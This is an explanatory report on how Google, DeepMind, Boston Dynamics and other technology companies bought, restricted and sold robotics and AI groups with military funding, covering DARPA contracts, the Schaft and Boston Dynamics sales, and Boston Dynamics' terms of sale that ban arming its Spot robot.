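# How tech companies bought, restricted and sold robotics and AI groups with military ties

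## Military money in robotics and AI, and the ways a company can limit it

Since 2013, several technology companies have bought robotics or artificial intelligence groups that took military money or had military customers. Some buyers later stopped or narrowed the military work, some resold the group, and some handed the work to another company. One group agreed to be sold on the promise that its technology would stay out of military use. The companies include Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, iRobot and Boston Dynamics. People still disagree about why they acted and whether the limits they announced lasted.

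In this report, a defense-linked unit is a company, team or product line that gets money from a military or supplies one. A use restriction is any rule a company sets on who may use its technology or for what purpose. A divestiture is an owner's sale or handover of a unit, a product line or a shareholding.

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion to fund autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (moving supplies under threat of attack), DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April.

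### What comes with the purchase

Military money often reaches robotics and AI long before there is a product to sell, and in the United States much of it comes from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, set up the agency in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes an agency with no laboratories of its own, where about 100 program managers, most of whom stay three to five years, pick ideas and pay others to pursue them. In fiscal 2020 companies did 62% of the work, worth $2.3 billion, and universities did 18%. A manager sets milestones before a program starts and typically funds a project for three to five years, long enough to learn whether the idea is feasible. A project that misses its milestones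 can lose its funding early. DARPA had a budget of $4.322 billion in fiscal 2026 and has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

DARPA often pays for research whose military purpose is unclear at first. A team can therefore spend years working on balance, grasping or machine vision with Pentagon money and never build anything that looks like a weapon. The usual example is Boston Dynamics, which developed legged robots under DARPA contracts before Google bought it. Many of the best people available to a buyer in such a field have had military funding.

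The technology is usually dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* applies the term to products, services, standards and processes "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications". EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarizes the European Union's similar definition, which expressly includes software. Both definitions depend on what the technology can do, regardless of its maker's intentions, so a company can give up every military contract and still sell a robot that an army would find useful.

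A purchase also does not end the military contracts a unit already holds. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, has different rules for share and asset purchases in *42.1204 Applicability of novation agreements*. If the buyer takes the shares, the contractor remains the same legal entity, and its contracts continue without a new agreement as long as it keeps the assets and does the work. If the buyer takes the assets instead, federal law forbids transferring the contracts unless the government consents, normally through a novation agreement. This is a three-way contract in which the buyer assumes the seller's obligations.

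A new owner can refuse further military contracts, but it cannot withdraw the rights the government gained under earlier ones. For noncommercial products, DFARS's *227.7103-5 Government rights*, part of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal acquisition rules, bases the government's rights in technical data on who paid for development. The government gets unlimited rights if it paid for everything. If the company shared the cost, the government may use the data for its own purposes for a negotiable period, nominally five years, and after that without limit. Small firms and nonprofits may keep the patent rights to inventions they make with federal money, but under the U.S. Code's *§ 202. Disposition of rights* the funding agency gets an irrevocable, paid-up license to use the inventions or have others use them on the government's behalf.

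Once an idea works, the Pentagon may pay for a prototype, often through an "other transaction agreement". This is a contract outside the standard purchasing rules, with terms the two sides can negotiate from scratch. Congress first gave DARPA this power in 1989. These agreements are meant to attract companies that would not otherwise put up with government procurement. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion under them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. If companies competed for the prototype and it succeeds, the Pentagon can give the winner the production work with no further competition, so a small research deal can lead to a much larger one. An executive order of April 2025, quoted in MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026),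 sets "a first preference for commercial solutions" and a general preference for these agreements.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a military contract in June 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists it at $200 million, for prototypes of advanced AI for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 of that at signing, so Breaking Defense (2025) called the contract worth "up to" $200 million. OpenAI described the work as a pilot program. Nine months later, HigherGov's contract database entry, *HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2.0 million committed, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027. Announced values like this one are a poor guide to how much a company earns from a military contract or gives up by dropping it.

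### Five ways to limit military work

A company that has acquired military ties, or wants to avoid them, can limit them in five main ways. These methods differ considerably in who can hold the company to its commitments.

| Way | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Can outsiders read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letting existing contracts run out | Nobody outside the company | The company, by bidding again | Notices and databases show sums and dates, seldom the contract |
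| Acquisition condition | The people who sold the company, if the promise is in the purchase contract | Buyer and sellers together; the buyer alone if the promise was informal | Rarely |
| Published company principles | The company itself | The company, at any time | Yes |
| Terms of sale | The supplier, against its customer | The supplier for future customers; both sides for a signed contract | Standard terms often; negotiated government terms rarely |
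| Divestiture | Nobody needs to once the sale closes | The former owner, by buying back in or starting again | The fact of the sale, yes; the sale contract, usually not |

Letting contracts run out is the quietest of these, and it avoids a breach. The company finishes what the unit has already agreed to do and seeks nothing new. It may not control the end date, though, because many federal contracts contain options. *Common Contracting Options and Considerations*, by the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, explains that an option is a right that belongs to the government alone. If the government extends the contract, the contractor has to perform. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.2* limits this by requiring a contract with options to specify its maximum duration or the most the government can buy. Outsiders can follow the contract dates in public records, but they can't tell whether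 the company has decided never to bid again or just hasn't bid yet.

An acquisition condition is a promise the buyer makes to the seller as part of the purchase, such as the one DeepMind's founders obtained from Google in 2014. It is formally stronger than a company policy because someone other than the company has a right to complain if it is broken. But the people with that right have often been paid by the buyer and gone to work for it, and they would struggle to show a court how a breach had harmed them. Staff who join later and members of the public are not parties to the deal and may never learn its exact wording.

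Anyone can read a company's published principles, but outsiders have no contractual right to enforce them. Pressure to follow them comes from employees, customers, investors and the press, who can compare the text with the company's behavior. The management that wrote the principles also interprets them, usually in private and one contract at a time.

Terms of sale are the contract a customer accepts when buying or leasing a product, and they may forbid certain uses. Of the five methods, only this one limits what other people do with a dual-use product after it is sold or leased. A supplier that discovers a forbidden use can sue, end the license, or withhold repairs and updates. Discovering one is easier with software on the supplier's own servers than with a machine in the field. A second-hand buyer may also never have agreed to the terms.

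Governments are also difficult to bind by contract. Some want "any lawful use" terms, which let them use an AI model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the supplier. In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over such limits led to the apparent cancellation of Anthropic's federal contracts, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered system of safeguards around the model. Such safeguards can block a use as it happens, whereas a contract clause only gives the supplier grounds to object.

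Divestiture removes the owner from military work but doesn't stop it, and may well help it continue, since the most likely buyer of a military unit is a company that wants military customers. Under the standard novation agreement, the seller of a unit's assets guarantees that the new owner will perform the contract, so a company that has publicly left the military business can remain the guarantor of a military contract for a while. If the government refuses to consent to the transfer, the original contractor stays responsible for the contract. A sale of the unit's shares avoids both the guarantee and the need for consent.

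### Testing whether a restriction held

A restriction has held if its text stayed in force, the company followed it, it survived a change of owner or leadership, and any breach had consequences. A restriction can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

A company's restriction is easiest to check when it is published, because archived copies of the web page show each edit. The company can delete the whole policy, or it can remove a specific ban and keep a general commitment to responsible use. Outsiders can't check a private promise this way, so they depend on what the parties choose to tell them.

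Whether a company has broken a pledge depends on the pledge's exact wording. A company that pledges not to build lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, can still sell an army logistics software, surveillance tools or a weapon whose operator approves every shot. Such sales may disappoint people who took the pledge for a ban on military work, but they don't break it. Records of military work are also incomplete. GAO found that the Pentagon has no systematic way to track which prototype agreements led to standard production contracts, so a reporter or an employee who finds no sign of military work has only weak evidence that there is none.

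A restriction may not last through a change of owner or leadership, because it often depends on the person who made it. After a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company's contracts still bind it, but the new board can change its policies. A rule that has only operated under the chief executive who announced it has not been tested by such a change.

Evidence that a company acted on a breach would be a canceled sale, a terminated license, a withdrawn service or a dismissed manager. Often no breach has come to light. That could mean that everyone complied or that nobody looked, so it is safer to call the restriction untested than successful.

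### Working out why a company acted

A company might limit military work for three main reasons: employee pressure, reputation and strategy. Employee pressure means that staff changed the decision by petition, refusal or resignation, or that managers feared losing people they could not easily replace. Reputation is concern about how customers, investors, governments or the public would see the company. Strategy means that the decision made business sense whether or not anyone objected, because the unit lost money, distracted from the main product or needed a different kind of owner. These motives overlap, since a company with a bad name among engineers also has trouble hiring, but they lead to different predictions. A company that gave way to its staff may return to military work once they have less leverage, while one that left because the business was poor will return when the business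 improves.

Statements made at the time are better evidence than memoirs or interviews years later, but they are written for an audience. A company selling a unit will tell shareholders about focus and growth, and tell its employees about values. Leaked messages are usually more candid, though the leaker chooses which ones to release. Fortune's account of Altman's meeting also depends on leaks. It relies on a person who was in the room and a summary that the magazine saw, and it describes what he told staff a few hours before he announced the deal in public.

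The order of events can rule out some explanations, since a protest that began after a decision did not cause it. An earlier protest may have caused it, but executives may also have been planning the same step for other reasons, so the order alone rarely shows why the company acted.

A commercial reason alone might quite often have been enough for a technology company to avoid military work. According to GAO, firms outside the defense industry cite several reasons for staying away that are unrelated to ethics: disputes over intellectual property, the time the Pentagon takes to award a contract, and the need for a special accounting system. Useful evidence includes how much money the company gave up, whether the unit was profitable, and whether similar companies with no protests made the same choice. Even where commercial reasons were sufficient, employees or bad publicity may have determined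 when the company acted and how much it promised in public.

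## Google buys and sells Boston Dynamics and Schaft, 2013 to 2018

Google bought eight robotics companies between June and December 2013. Andy Rubin, who had run Google's Android phone software until earlier that year, led the purchases. Google said little about them before *The New York Times* reported them in December. Seven of the companies were start-ups. Boston Dynamics, which Google bought last, was 21 years old and had worked mainly for the Pentagon.

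James Hasik, a defense analyst, listed the others a few months later in the Atlantic Council's *How is DARPA supposed to build its Cylons*. Industrial Perception worked on computer vision and on robotic arms that load and unload trucks. Meka built humanoid robots and arms, and Redwood Robotics was a joint venture in the same field. Holomni made wheels that roll in any direction. Bot & Dolly made robotic camera systems, which filmmakers had recently used to shoot *Gravity*, and its sister company Autofuss did advertising and design. Schaft, in Tokyo, built a two-legged robot and, like Boston Dynamics, had taken money from DARPA.

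Rubin called the project a "moonshot", Google's word for its more outlandish long-term schemes. Google didn't say what it wanted the robots for. *The New York Times* suggested warehouse work, package delivery and care of the elderly, according to Weiss's *Google Extends Its Robotics Reach With Boston Dynamics Buyout* (2013). Google also didn't disclose the price of Boston Dynamics. Robohub's *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale* (2016) repeats an estimate of $60 million plus stock options for the company, which then had 80 employees.

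### What Boston Dynamics had built for the military

Marc Raibert, a former professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. The company had won about $140 million in Pentagon contracts since 2000, while Google's defense income over the same years was $300,000, according to an *Independent* article carried by the NZ Herald. The yearly figures in Government Contracts Won's *Boston Dynamics, Inc*, a private compilation of federal data, total $154 million by the end of 2013. About $111 million of that dates from 2010 to 2013, so Google bought the company close to the peak of its military business.

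DARPA paid for most of the robots that made Boston Dynamics famous. BuzzFeed News' *Google Joins The Military-Industrial Complex* lists BigDog, a four-legged machine for carrying soldiers' supplies over rough ground; Cheetah, which held the speed record for legged robots; PETMAN, which walked like a person; RiSE, which climbed walls; and Atlas, a humanoid. None was a weapon, though the Pentagon often intended them for use in the field. One $10 million contract paid for a dog-like robot that could jump over obstacles a meter tall, and Defense Industry Daily reported that the priority was a machine to carry loads alongside Marines and other troops.

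The Legged Squad Support System, or LS3, came closest to being military equipment. DARPA gave Boston Dynamics a $32 million contract in 2010 for the robot, a much bigger relative of BigDog. DARPA's partner was the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which tests new equipment for the Marines. Army Technology reported that they wanted a quiet walking machine of about 1,250 pounds that could carry at least 400 pounds, find its own way, and keep going for 24 hours over as much as 20 miles. In September 2013, three months before Google's purchase, DARPA added $10 million for a more reliable version with better protection against small-arms fire and "a quiet power supply for stealth operations", as Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013) reported. The company had until March 31, 2015 to finish.

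Reporters covering the purchase mostly mentioned a different contract, for the Atlas robot. DARPA was paying $10,882,438 for a set of identical humanoid robots for its Robotics Challenge, a contest in disaster response. The teams that wrote the best software in a simulated round would each get a robot, and Boston Dynamics would maintain the robots and send people to support them in the field, according to AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA*. The contract was cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning the government covers the contractor's costs and adds a set fee. Southern, in *Google Acquires Military Robot-Maker Boston Dynamics*, called it "freshly inked", but the award notice copied by SAM Daily (2012) dates it to August 10, 2012, sixteen months before Google bought the company.

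### What Google promised

Google executives told *The New York Times* that Google would carry out the existing military contracts but had no plans to move toward "becoming a military contractor on its own", in the wording Weiss quotes. This remark was narrower than much of the later commentary suggests.

Honoring the existing contracts was hardly a concession, since abandoning them would have been a breach. Having no plan to take on new work is also different from promising not to. The words "on its own" are ambiguous too. They could mean that Google would not seek military work beyond what Boston Dynamics already did, or only that Google itself would stay out while its new subsidiary kept bidding.

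Google partly clarified this a month later, when it told Popular Science that it was not pursuing new military contracts (*Google Rumored to be Pulling its Team From the DARPA Robotics Challenge*). The statement described what Google was doing at the time and set no rule for later, but it seemed to cover the robotics companies as well as Google itself. In practice, Google had chosen to let the existing contracts run out.

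Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told the *Independent* he feared that the "multimillion-dollar lure of military contracts" would draw Google in. Brian Gerkey, who ran the Open Source Robotics Foundation, told *Popular Science* that, ethics aside, the defense market was too small to interest Google. His foundation supplied simulation software for the Robotics Challenge under a DARPA contract. Margins on military robots might be higher, but armies need only a limited number of them. If Gerkey was right, Google was giving up very little, and its promise is weak evidence of any moral objection to military work.

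### Schaft takes DARPA's money and then turns it down

Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi founded Schaft so that they could take money from DARPA. They wanted to enter the agency's Robotics Challenge, and DARPA was trying hard to attract foreign teams. The two had worked on humanoid robots at the University of Tokyo for about a decade and had developed a compact liquid-cooled motor that delivered high speed and torque without overheating. They had also developed a pair of legs so steady that Urata demonstrated them by kicking them repeatedly.

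As University of Tokyo researchers, Urata and Nakanishi could not accept funds from a military agency, even to build a rescue robot, IEEE Spectrum reported. Japanese academics had mostly kept away from military research since the Second World War, and the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, had declared its opposition to research for war in 1950 and 1967. Urata and Nakanishi resigned and set up Schaft in 2012 with two colleagues, Narito Suzuki and Takashi Kato, and the work continued outside the university.

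Japanese investors were reluctant to back Schaft, although Kato eventually raised some money from an incubator and an investment firm. Accounts differ on whether Google or Schaft made the first approach. According to IEEE Spectrum, Google approached Schaft in the middle of 2013 and Kato negotiated the sale. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei later reported that Schaft, short of capital, had asked Google for help (reproduced in S&T Office Tokyo's *Google parent to pull plug on bipedal robot development*).

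The challenge's first physical round, the trials, took place at a Florida speedway on December 20 and 21, 2013, a week after the news about Boston Dynamics. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks modeled on a disaster site, including driving a vehicle, clearing debris, climbing a ladder and connecting a fire hose. Schaft scored 27 out of 32 points, and the runner-up, IHMC Robotics from Florida, scored 20, according to DARPA (2013). Gill Pratt, who ran the challenge for DARPA, had said beforehand that it would be a thrill if a single team reached half the points. Gizmodo's *Google's newly acquired Schaft robot walks away a winner* noted that seven of the teams competed with Atlas robots. Google therefore owned both the winner and the maker of many of its rivals' robots.

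The top eight teams could each receive up to $1 million from DARPA to prepare for the finals. In January 2014 a participant in the challenge told Popular Science that Google would withdraw Schaft because it did not want more military funds. Google dismissed this as rumor and speculation.

The rumor was only partly right, because Schaft switched to the contest's self-funded track on March 21 but did not leave, as IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals* reported. DARPA gave the money to other teams, and two more could now receive up to $500,000 each, according to its *Field of Competitors Expands for DRC Finals* (2014). On June 26, DARPA (2014) announced that Schaft had withdrawn from the finals to concentrate on its first commercial product.

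Google's decision to turn down $1 million looks like a policy against taking military money. It cost Google almost nothing, and a company that cared only about its budget would have had no reason to refuse. Such a policy makes it harder to explain the withdrawal from the contest three months later, because Schaft was already funding its own entry. Google may not have wanted to win the $2 million prize, which would also have come from the Pentagon. But the finals were a year away and would have taken much of the engineers' time, so the commercial reason is believable too.

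Hasik considered several explanations for Google's retreat from DARPA, including ethical objections and the mistrust of government that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Hasik thought it more likely that Google wanted to build up robotics on a large scale and had enough money to do so without asking the government. He also thought the retreat hurt the Pentagon, which was losing access to some of the best robotics engineers. Hasik wrongly wrote that Boston Dynamics had left the challenge along with Schaft, when it still had Atlas robots to maintain.

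### The military contracts run out

Boston Dynamics could not exit as quickly, because DARPA had already bought its work. The Verge, quoted in *Google & DARPA want divorce* (Payne, 2014), described Google and DARPA as in "a shotgun marriage" that would last at least a year.

New military funding soon fell sharply. CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* (2014) found $31.2 million from DARPA, the Army and the Navy in the 2013 procurement records for unclassified projects. For January to mid-July 2014, it found only one payment, $1.1 million from DARPA in April for the Robotics Challenge. Government Contracts Won gives yearly totals through to the sale.

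| Year | Net Pentagon awards to Boston Dynamics | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | $18.5 million | DARPA orders LS3 |
| 2011 | $26.9 million | |
| 2012 | $34.2 million | DARPA orders Atlas |
| 2013 | $31.2 million | DARPA extends LS3; Google buys the company |
| 2014 | −$3.8 million | Marines try LS3 in Hawaii; Rubin leaves Google |
| 2015 | $1.7 million | Marines try Spot, then shelve both robots |
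| 2016 | −$1,094 | Bloomberg reports that the company is for sale |
| 2017 | −$79,796 | SoftBank agrees to buy it |

The total from 2014 to 2017 was about minus $2.1 million. A negative figure usually means that an agency took back more money than it newly committed, which often happens when old contracts close.

These figures are the amounts the government committed, and the work could come a year or two later. The drop after 2013 therefore shows that Boston Dynamics had stopped winning new contracts, while its engineers were still working on the old ones. In July 2014, seven months into Google's ownership, a company of Marines took LS3 across rough terrain on Oahu during RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise. Google declined to discuss the work with CIO.

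In September 2015 employees of DARPA and Boston Dynamics spent a week at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, teaching Marines to operate Spot, a smaller electric robot. In one drill Spot entered a building ahead of the troops to look for enemies. Ben Swilling, a roboticist at Boston Dynamics, suggested using it to scout or carry loads, according to the Marine Corps report *Four-legged robot runs toward potential future with Marine infantry* (Keenan 2015). The training took place more than five months after the LS3 extension should have ended. Space Daily's *US Marine Corps rules out robotic dog mule* attributes Spot to the original $32 million LS3 contract. If that is right, Google was still only fulfilling a contract it had inherited. The yearly totals don't show whether the $1.7 million that the Pentagon committed in 2015 was a late addition to that contract or something new.

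That December, the Marines decided against using LS3 and Spot. Both robots went into storage with no further experiments planned, after the Pentagon had spent more than $42 million on LS3, Stars and Stripes' *Marines send robodogs to the pound* reported. LS3 had a gasoline engine that sounded like a lawnmower. In *Marine Corps Sends Robotic Mule To The Glue Factory*, Clark (2015) quoted Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Warfighting Lab, calling it "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". The Marines had also struggled to work out how to repair it in the field and where it belonged in a patrol, according to *Marine Corps Powers Down Robotic Mule* (2015). Spot was quiet, but it could carry only about 40 pounds and needed someone to steer it. Raibert replied that BigDog had been noisy but later machines were considerably quieter, according to Darrow (2015), in *Why the Marines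 Don't Want Google's Robot Soldiers in Combat*.

LS3's noise problem predated Google's ownership of the company. DARPA had asked for a quiet machine in 2010 and paid for a quieter engine in September 2013, so the failure can't be blamed on Google's lack of interest in military work. If LS3 had worked, the Marines might have wanted to buy it in quantity, and Google would have had to refuse a production order or explain why it was taking one.

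### The leaked messages of 2015 and 2016

Rubin left Google in October 2014, less than a year after the company bought Boston Dynamics. In 2018, press reports linked the departure to an accusation of sexual misconduct, which Rubin denied. James Kuffner, who had co-founded the robotics group with Rubin, left a year after Rubin did, according to HRI Podcast's *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (2022). Their departures left the group, known inside Google as Replicant, without the people who knew why it had bought these particular companies. Meanwhile, Google had reorganized under a holding company, Alphabet, whose managers expected the smaller businesses to earn substantial sums.

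On November 11, 2015, Jonathan Rosenberg, an adviser to Alphabet's chief executive who was temporarily in charge of Replicant, held a meeting about the group's future. Someone accidentally posted the minutes and several later emails to a forum that other Google workers could read, and an employee passed them to Bloomberg. The blog post *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up for Sale in Robotics Retreat* (pbokelly, 2016) reproduces part of Bloomberg's story. Rosenberg told the meeting that the group could not put 30% or more of its resources into "things that take ten years", and that its revenue needed to cover its expenses within a few years.

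Replicant moved into X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental projects, the following month. X's head, Astro Teller, warned Replicant's staff that X would reassign them if robotics did not prove useful to Google, 9to5Google reported.

The worry about public image appears in a different set of messages, about a video Boston Dynamics released in February 2016. The video showed a new Atlas keeping its balance while a man pushed it with a hockey stick. It drew 14 million views, according to Digital Trends. Courtney Hohne, a communications director at Google, wrote to colleagues that the technology press was excited but that there were also "some negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". Hohne asked them to "distance X from this video" and did not want to comment on it, because Google was unwilling to answer most of the questions it raised.

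On March 17, 2016, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet was trying to sell Boston Dynamics. According to Vanian's (2016) summary of the story, *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company*, executives had concluded that the company was unlikely to have "a marketable product in the next few years", and Boston Dynamics had found it hard to work with Google's other robotics teams in California and Tokyo. Bloomberg named Amazon and Toyota as possible buyers.

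Rosenberg demanded revenue three months before the Atlas video existed, so that concern was separate from Hohne's, though the same article reported both. Hohne's email was about how X should react to the video and contained no argument for selling the company. According to Hohne, the robot's appearance and the threat to jobs frightened people. A humanoid built entirely with civilian money would probably have caused the same reaction.

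### SoftBank buys one company and not the other

The sale took another fifteen months. On June 9, 2017, the Japanese technology group SoftBank said it would buy both Boston Dynamics and Schaft on undisclosed terms (Reuters in Fortune, *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet*, 2017). Both had been on Google's for-sale list (Tobe, *Finally! Google sells Boston Dynamics to SoftBank*, 2017). SoftBank already sold Pepper, a small humanoid that greets customers in shops. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, talked about robots that would make life "easier, safer and more fulfilling". The carmaker Hyundai later bought Boston Dynamics from SoftBank.

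Alphabet never completed its sale of Schaft, although many accounts still list the company as sold. By the time the sale was announced, Schaft had built a two-legged robot that climbed stairs, carried 125 pounds and moved through tight spaces, but it had no product on the market. The deal then stalled without any public explanation, and in November 2018 Alphabet told Nikkei that it was closing the company.

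Accounts differ on why the sale of Schaft to SoftBank failed. Nikkei's sources said that one or more Schaft employees had refused to join SoftBank. Alphabet's spokesperson attributed it to "Softbank's decision not to move forward with the Schaft acquisition", and VentureBeat's *Alphabet shuts down Schaft robotics team* also reported that SoftBank had reneged. Both could be true, since a robotics start-up is worth little to a buyer without its engineers. Alphabet said it had considered many other options before deciding to close Schaft, and it helped the employees look for jobs. Nakanishi later joined Gitai, a Japanese start-up that builds robots for space, according to The Bridge's *Japanese 'robotics legend' joins telexistence startup Gitai as COO*.

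### Did Google sell because of the military ties?

People often say that Google sold Boston Dynamics, less than four years after buying it, because the company's history of building machines for the Marines conflicted with Google's motto, "don't be evil". Some evidence supports this explanation. Google ruled out new military contracts within weeks of the purchase, and Schaft gave up $1 million that it only had to request. The Robot Report suggested in 2016 that Google wanted to avoid a backlash against "killer robots", a worry that goes beyond Hohne's email by connecting Google's image with war.

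The timing, however, suggests that military ties were not the reason for the sale. Google had stopped new military funding for Boston Dynamics in 2014. When Alphabet put the company up for sale two years later, the Atlas and LS3 work was over or nearly over, the Marines had put their robots into storage, and hardly any Pentagon income remained. Google therefore had no need to sell the company to end its military ties.

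Although Schaft had built a rescue robot, turned down DARPA's money and left DARPA's contest to work on a commercial product, Alphabet still listed it for sale alongside Boston Dynamics and closed it when the sale fell through. By 2016, both companies were still building expensive walking robots that nobody was ready to buy. MIT Technology Review's *Google is closing a bipedal robot project* suggested that Alphabet might now prefer more practical machines, such as conventional robotic arms for factories and warehouses.

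Rob Cheek of Hyundai, which now owns Boston Dynamics, gave a similar explanation to HRI Podcast in 2022. He said Google was a software company that had dabbled in robots and lost interest after the head of the division left. His account agrees with the minutes of Rosenberg's meeting, but it is weaker evidence because he works for the present owner and was speaking years later.

There is no sign that employees forced Google to sell Boston Dynamics. A Google worker leaked the documents, but the accounts of the sale mention no petition or resignations over the company. The staff protests that led to Google's AI principles came in 2018, after the sale.

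The military ties may still have contributed indirectly to the sale. Before Google bought it, Boston Dynamics had won $65 million in Pentagon awards in 2012 and 2013 together, more than the $60 million in cash that Google reportedly paid for it. At least some of that money came under cost-plus contracts, which cover a contractor's expenses, and covering expenses was what Rosenberg asked for in November 2015. When Google turned away new military work, it cut off the only large source of income the company had ever had. Nothing replaced that income, and Alphabet then sold the company for not earning enough.

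This is an inference, and Rosenberg doesn't make the connection in the quoted remarks. Even without Google's policy, DARPA might have lost interest in walking robots after the LS3 trials, and $30 million a year would have meant little to Alphabet, whose experimental businesses lost $727 million in one quarter of 2018. Still, I think it's too simple to call the sale purely commercial, since Google's policy had helped make the business look so poor.

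### Whether the promise held

Google kept its word on the existing contracts. DARPA received its Atlas robots, and the Marines tested LS3 and Spot for two years. The evidence that Google also kept its word on new work is nearly as strong. Net Pentagon awards fell from $31.2 million in 2013 to a negative total for the next four years combined, and the only doubt concerns the $1.7 million recorded for 2015. These figures would not include classified contracts.

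The policy also outlasted Rubin and the move to Alphabet, but as far as outsiders can tell, Google never had to turn down a contract it badly wanted. The Marines had rejected the one robot that might have led to a large order, and Rubin's successors wanted commercial products.

Google said in 2013 that it had no plan to do military contracting itself. By 2018 its employees were protesting against its work on a Pentagon drone project, which had nothing to do with walking robots but was clearly military contracting. Strictly speaking, Google had changed its plan without breaking a promise.

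SoftBank had no obligation to continue Google's policy at Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics itself set the next limit on the robots' military use, in its terms of sale.

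## Boston Dynamics' ban on arming its robots, 2019 to 2026

Boston Dynamics began leasing its first commercial robot in 2019, while SoftBank owned the company. The robot, Spot, was a smaller successor to a four-legged machine of the same name that the Marines had tried and put into storage. Boston Dynamics had relied mainly on Pentagon research money before Google bought it. It now wanted builders, power companies and factories as customers, and it required each customer to agree not to use Spot to hurt or frighten people.

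That rule is still in the company's contracts, even after a change of owner. Armies and police forces can buy Spot as long as they accept the same ban.

### Hyundai takes over

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, agreed in December 2020 to buy 80% of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion. It took control in June 2021. SoftBank kept the other 20%, along with a right to sell those shares to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics did not list on a US stock exchange. In July 2026 SoftBank used that right to sell its last 9.65%, as Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*. Hyundai said it was reviewing the purchase under its internal procedures. Once the purchase closes, companies in the Hyundai group and its executive chair, Chung Euisun, will own all of Boston Dynamics.

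Hyundai's group also includes Hyundai Rotem, which makes trains and builds tanks for the South Korean army. The group therefore has less reason than Google did to worry about military customers, and it could use a walking robot for military purposes itself.

### What the terms forbid

The earliest account of the ban dates from November 2019. Michael Perry, the company's vice president for business development, said the leases prohibited customers from using Spot to "physically harm or intimidate people", according to WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog* (2019). Perry said Boston Dynamics preferred leasing to selling partly because it could take a robot back from a customer who broke the lease.

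The company gave up that advantage in June 2020, when it put Spot on open sale in the United States for $74,500. CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale* (2020) reported that buyers had to agree not to arm the robot or intentionally use it as a weapon. Seth Davis, who led the company's field applications work, said the rule also covered "simulating harming people", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Perry seems to have read it the same way, since he refused to sell Spot to a haunted house that wanted it to startle visitors.

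By April 2021, two months before Hyundai took control, the terms barred customers from using Spot as a weapon, "to enable any weapon", or to hurt or intimidate people or animals. This wording appears in techyes' *The French army is testing Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot*, a copy of an article from The Verge. The current *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, dated December 11, 2025, contain the same words, so the central ban remains unchanged after more than four years of Hyundai's ownership.

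The ban on harm and intimidation depends on the user's intention and doesn't require a weapon. A security guard who deliberately chased a trespasser with an unarmed Spot would probably break it. The ban on enabling a weapon clearly covers a gun mount. It might also cover a Spot that finds targets for someone else's gun, but the terms don't define "enable". Buyers also agree to follow Boston Dynamics' ethical principles, under which the company refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or "autonomous targeting systems".

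Neither document excludes any type of customer. The principles include work for governments "tasked with preserving safety and security" in the company's mission, provided it complies with the ban. Before Spot went on sale, founder Marc Raibert predicted that it would "probably have military customers", according to The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog*. In 2020 a spokesperson told VentureBeat that police could buy Spot for dangerous jobs such as inspecting suspicious packages.

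The terms now place extra duties on American police departments. Before its first robot arrives, a department must publish a policy for using it, which should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons. The department must also enroll in a training course and review with Boston Dynamics how it will communicate with the public. Press accounts from 2019 to 2021 don't mention these duties, so the company may have added them later, but those accounts quote only a sentence or two of the contract.

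### What happens to a customer who breaks the ban

A buyer who arms a Spot loses the warranty and automatically loses the license to the software that runs the robot. Boston Dynamics may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*, also dated December 11, 2025, give the company wider powers over leased robots because it still owns them.

| | Robot the customer has bought | Robot the customer leases |
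| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection by Boston Dynamics | No general right | Yes, on ten days' written notice |
| What triggers the penalties | Actual use for harm or as a weapon | A breach, or "credible information" that the customer intends one |
| Main penalties | Software license ends; company may disable the robot | Company may cancel the lease, demand all remaining rent and repossess the robot |
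| Passing the robot on | Usually allowed, but the software license is not transferable | Only with the company's written consent |

The customer also takes on much of the financial risk. If an armed Spot injures someone, the customer generally has to cover the claims against Boston Dynamics. The contract normally stops both sides from suing each other for indirect losses, but a customer who breaks the ban loses that protection. Boston Dynamics could then try to recover, for example, sales it lost because of a video of an armed Spot.

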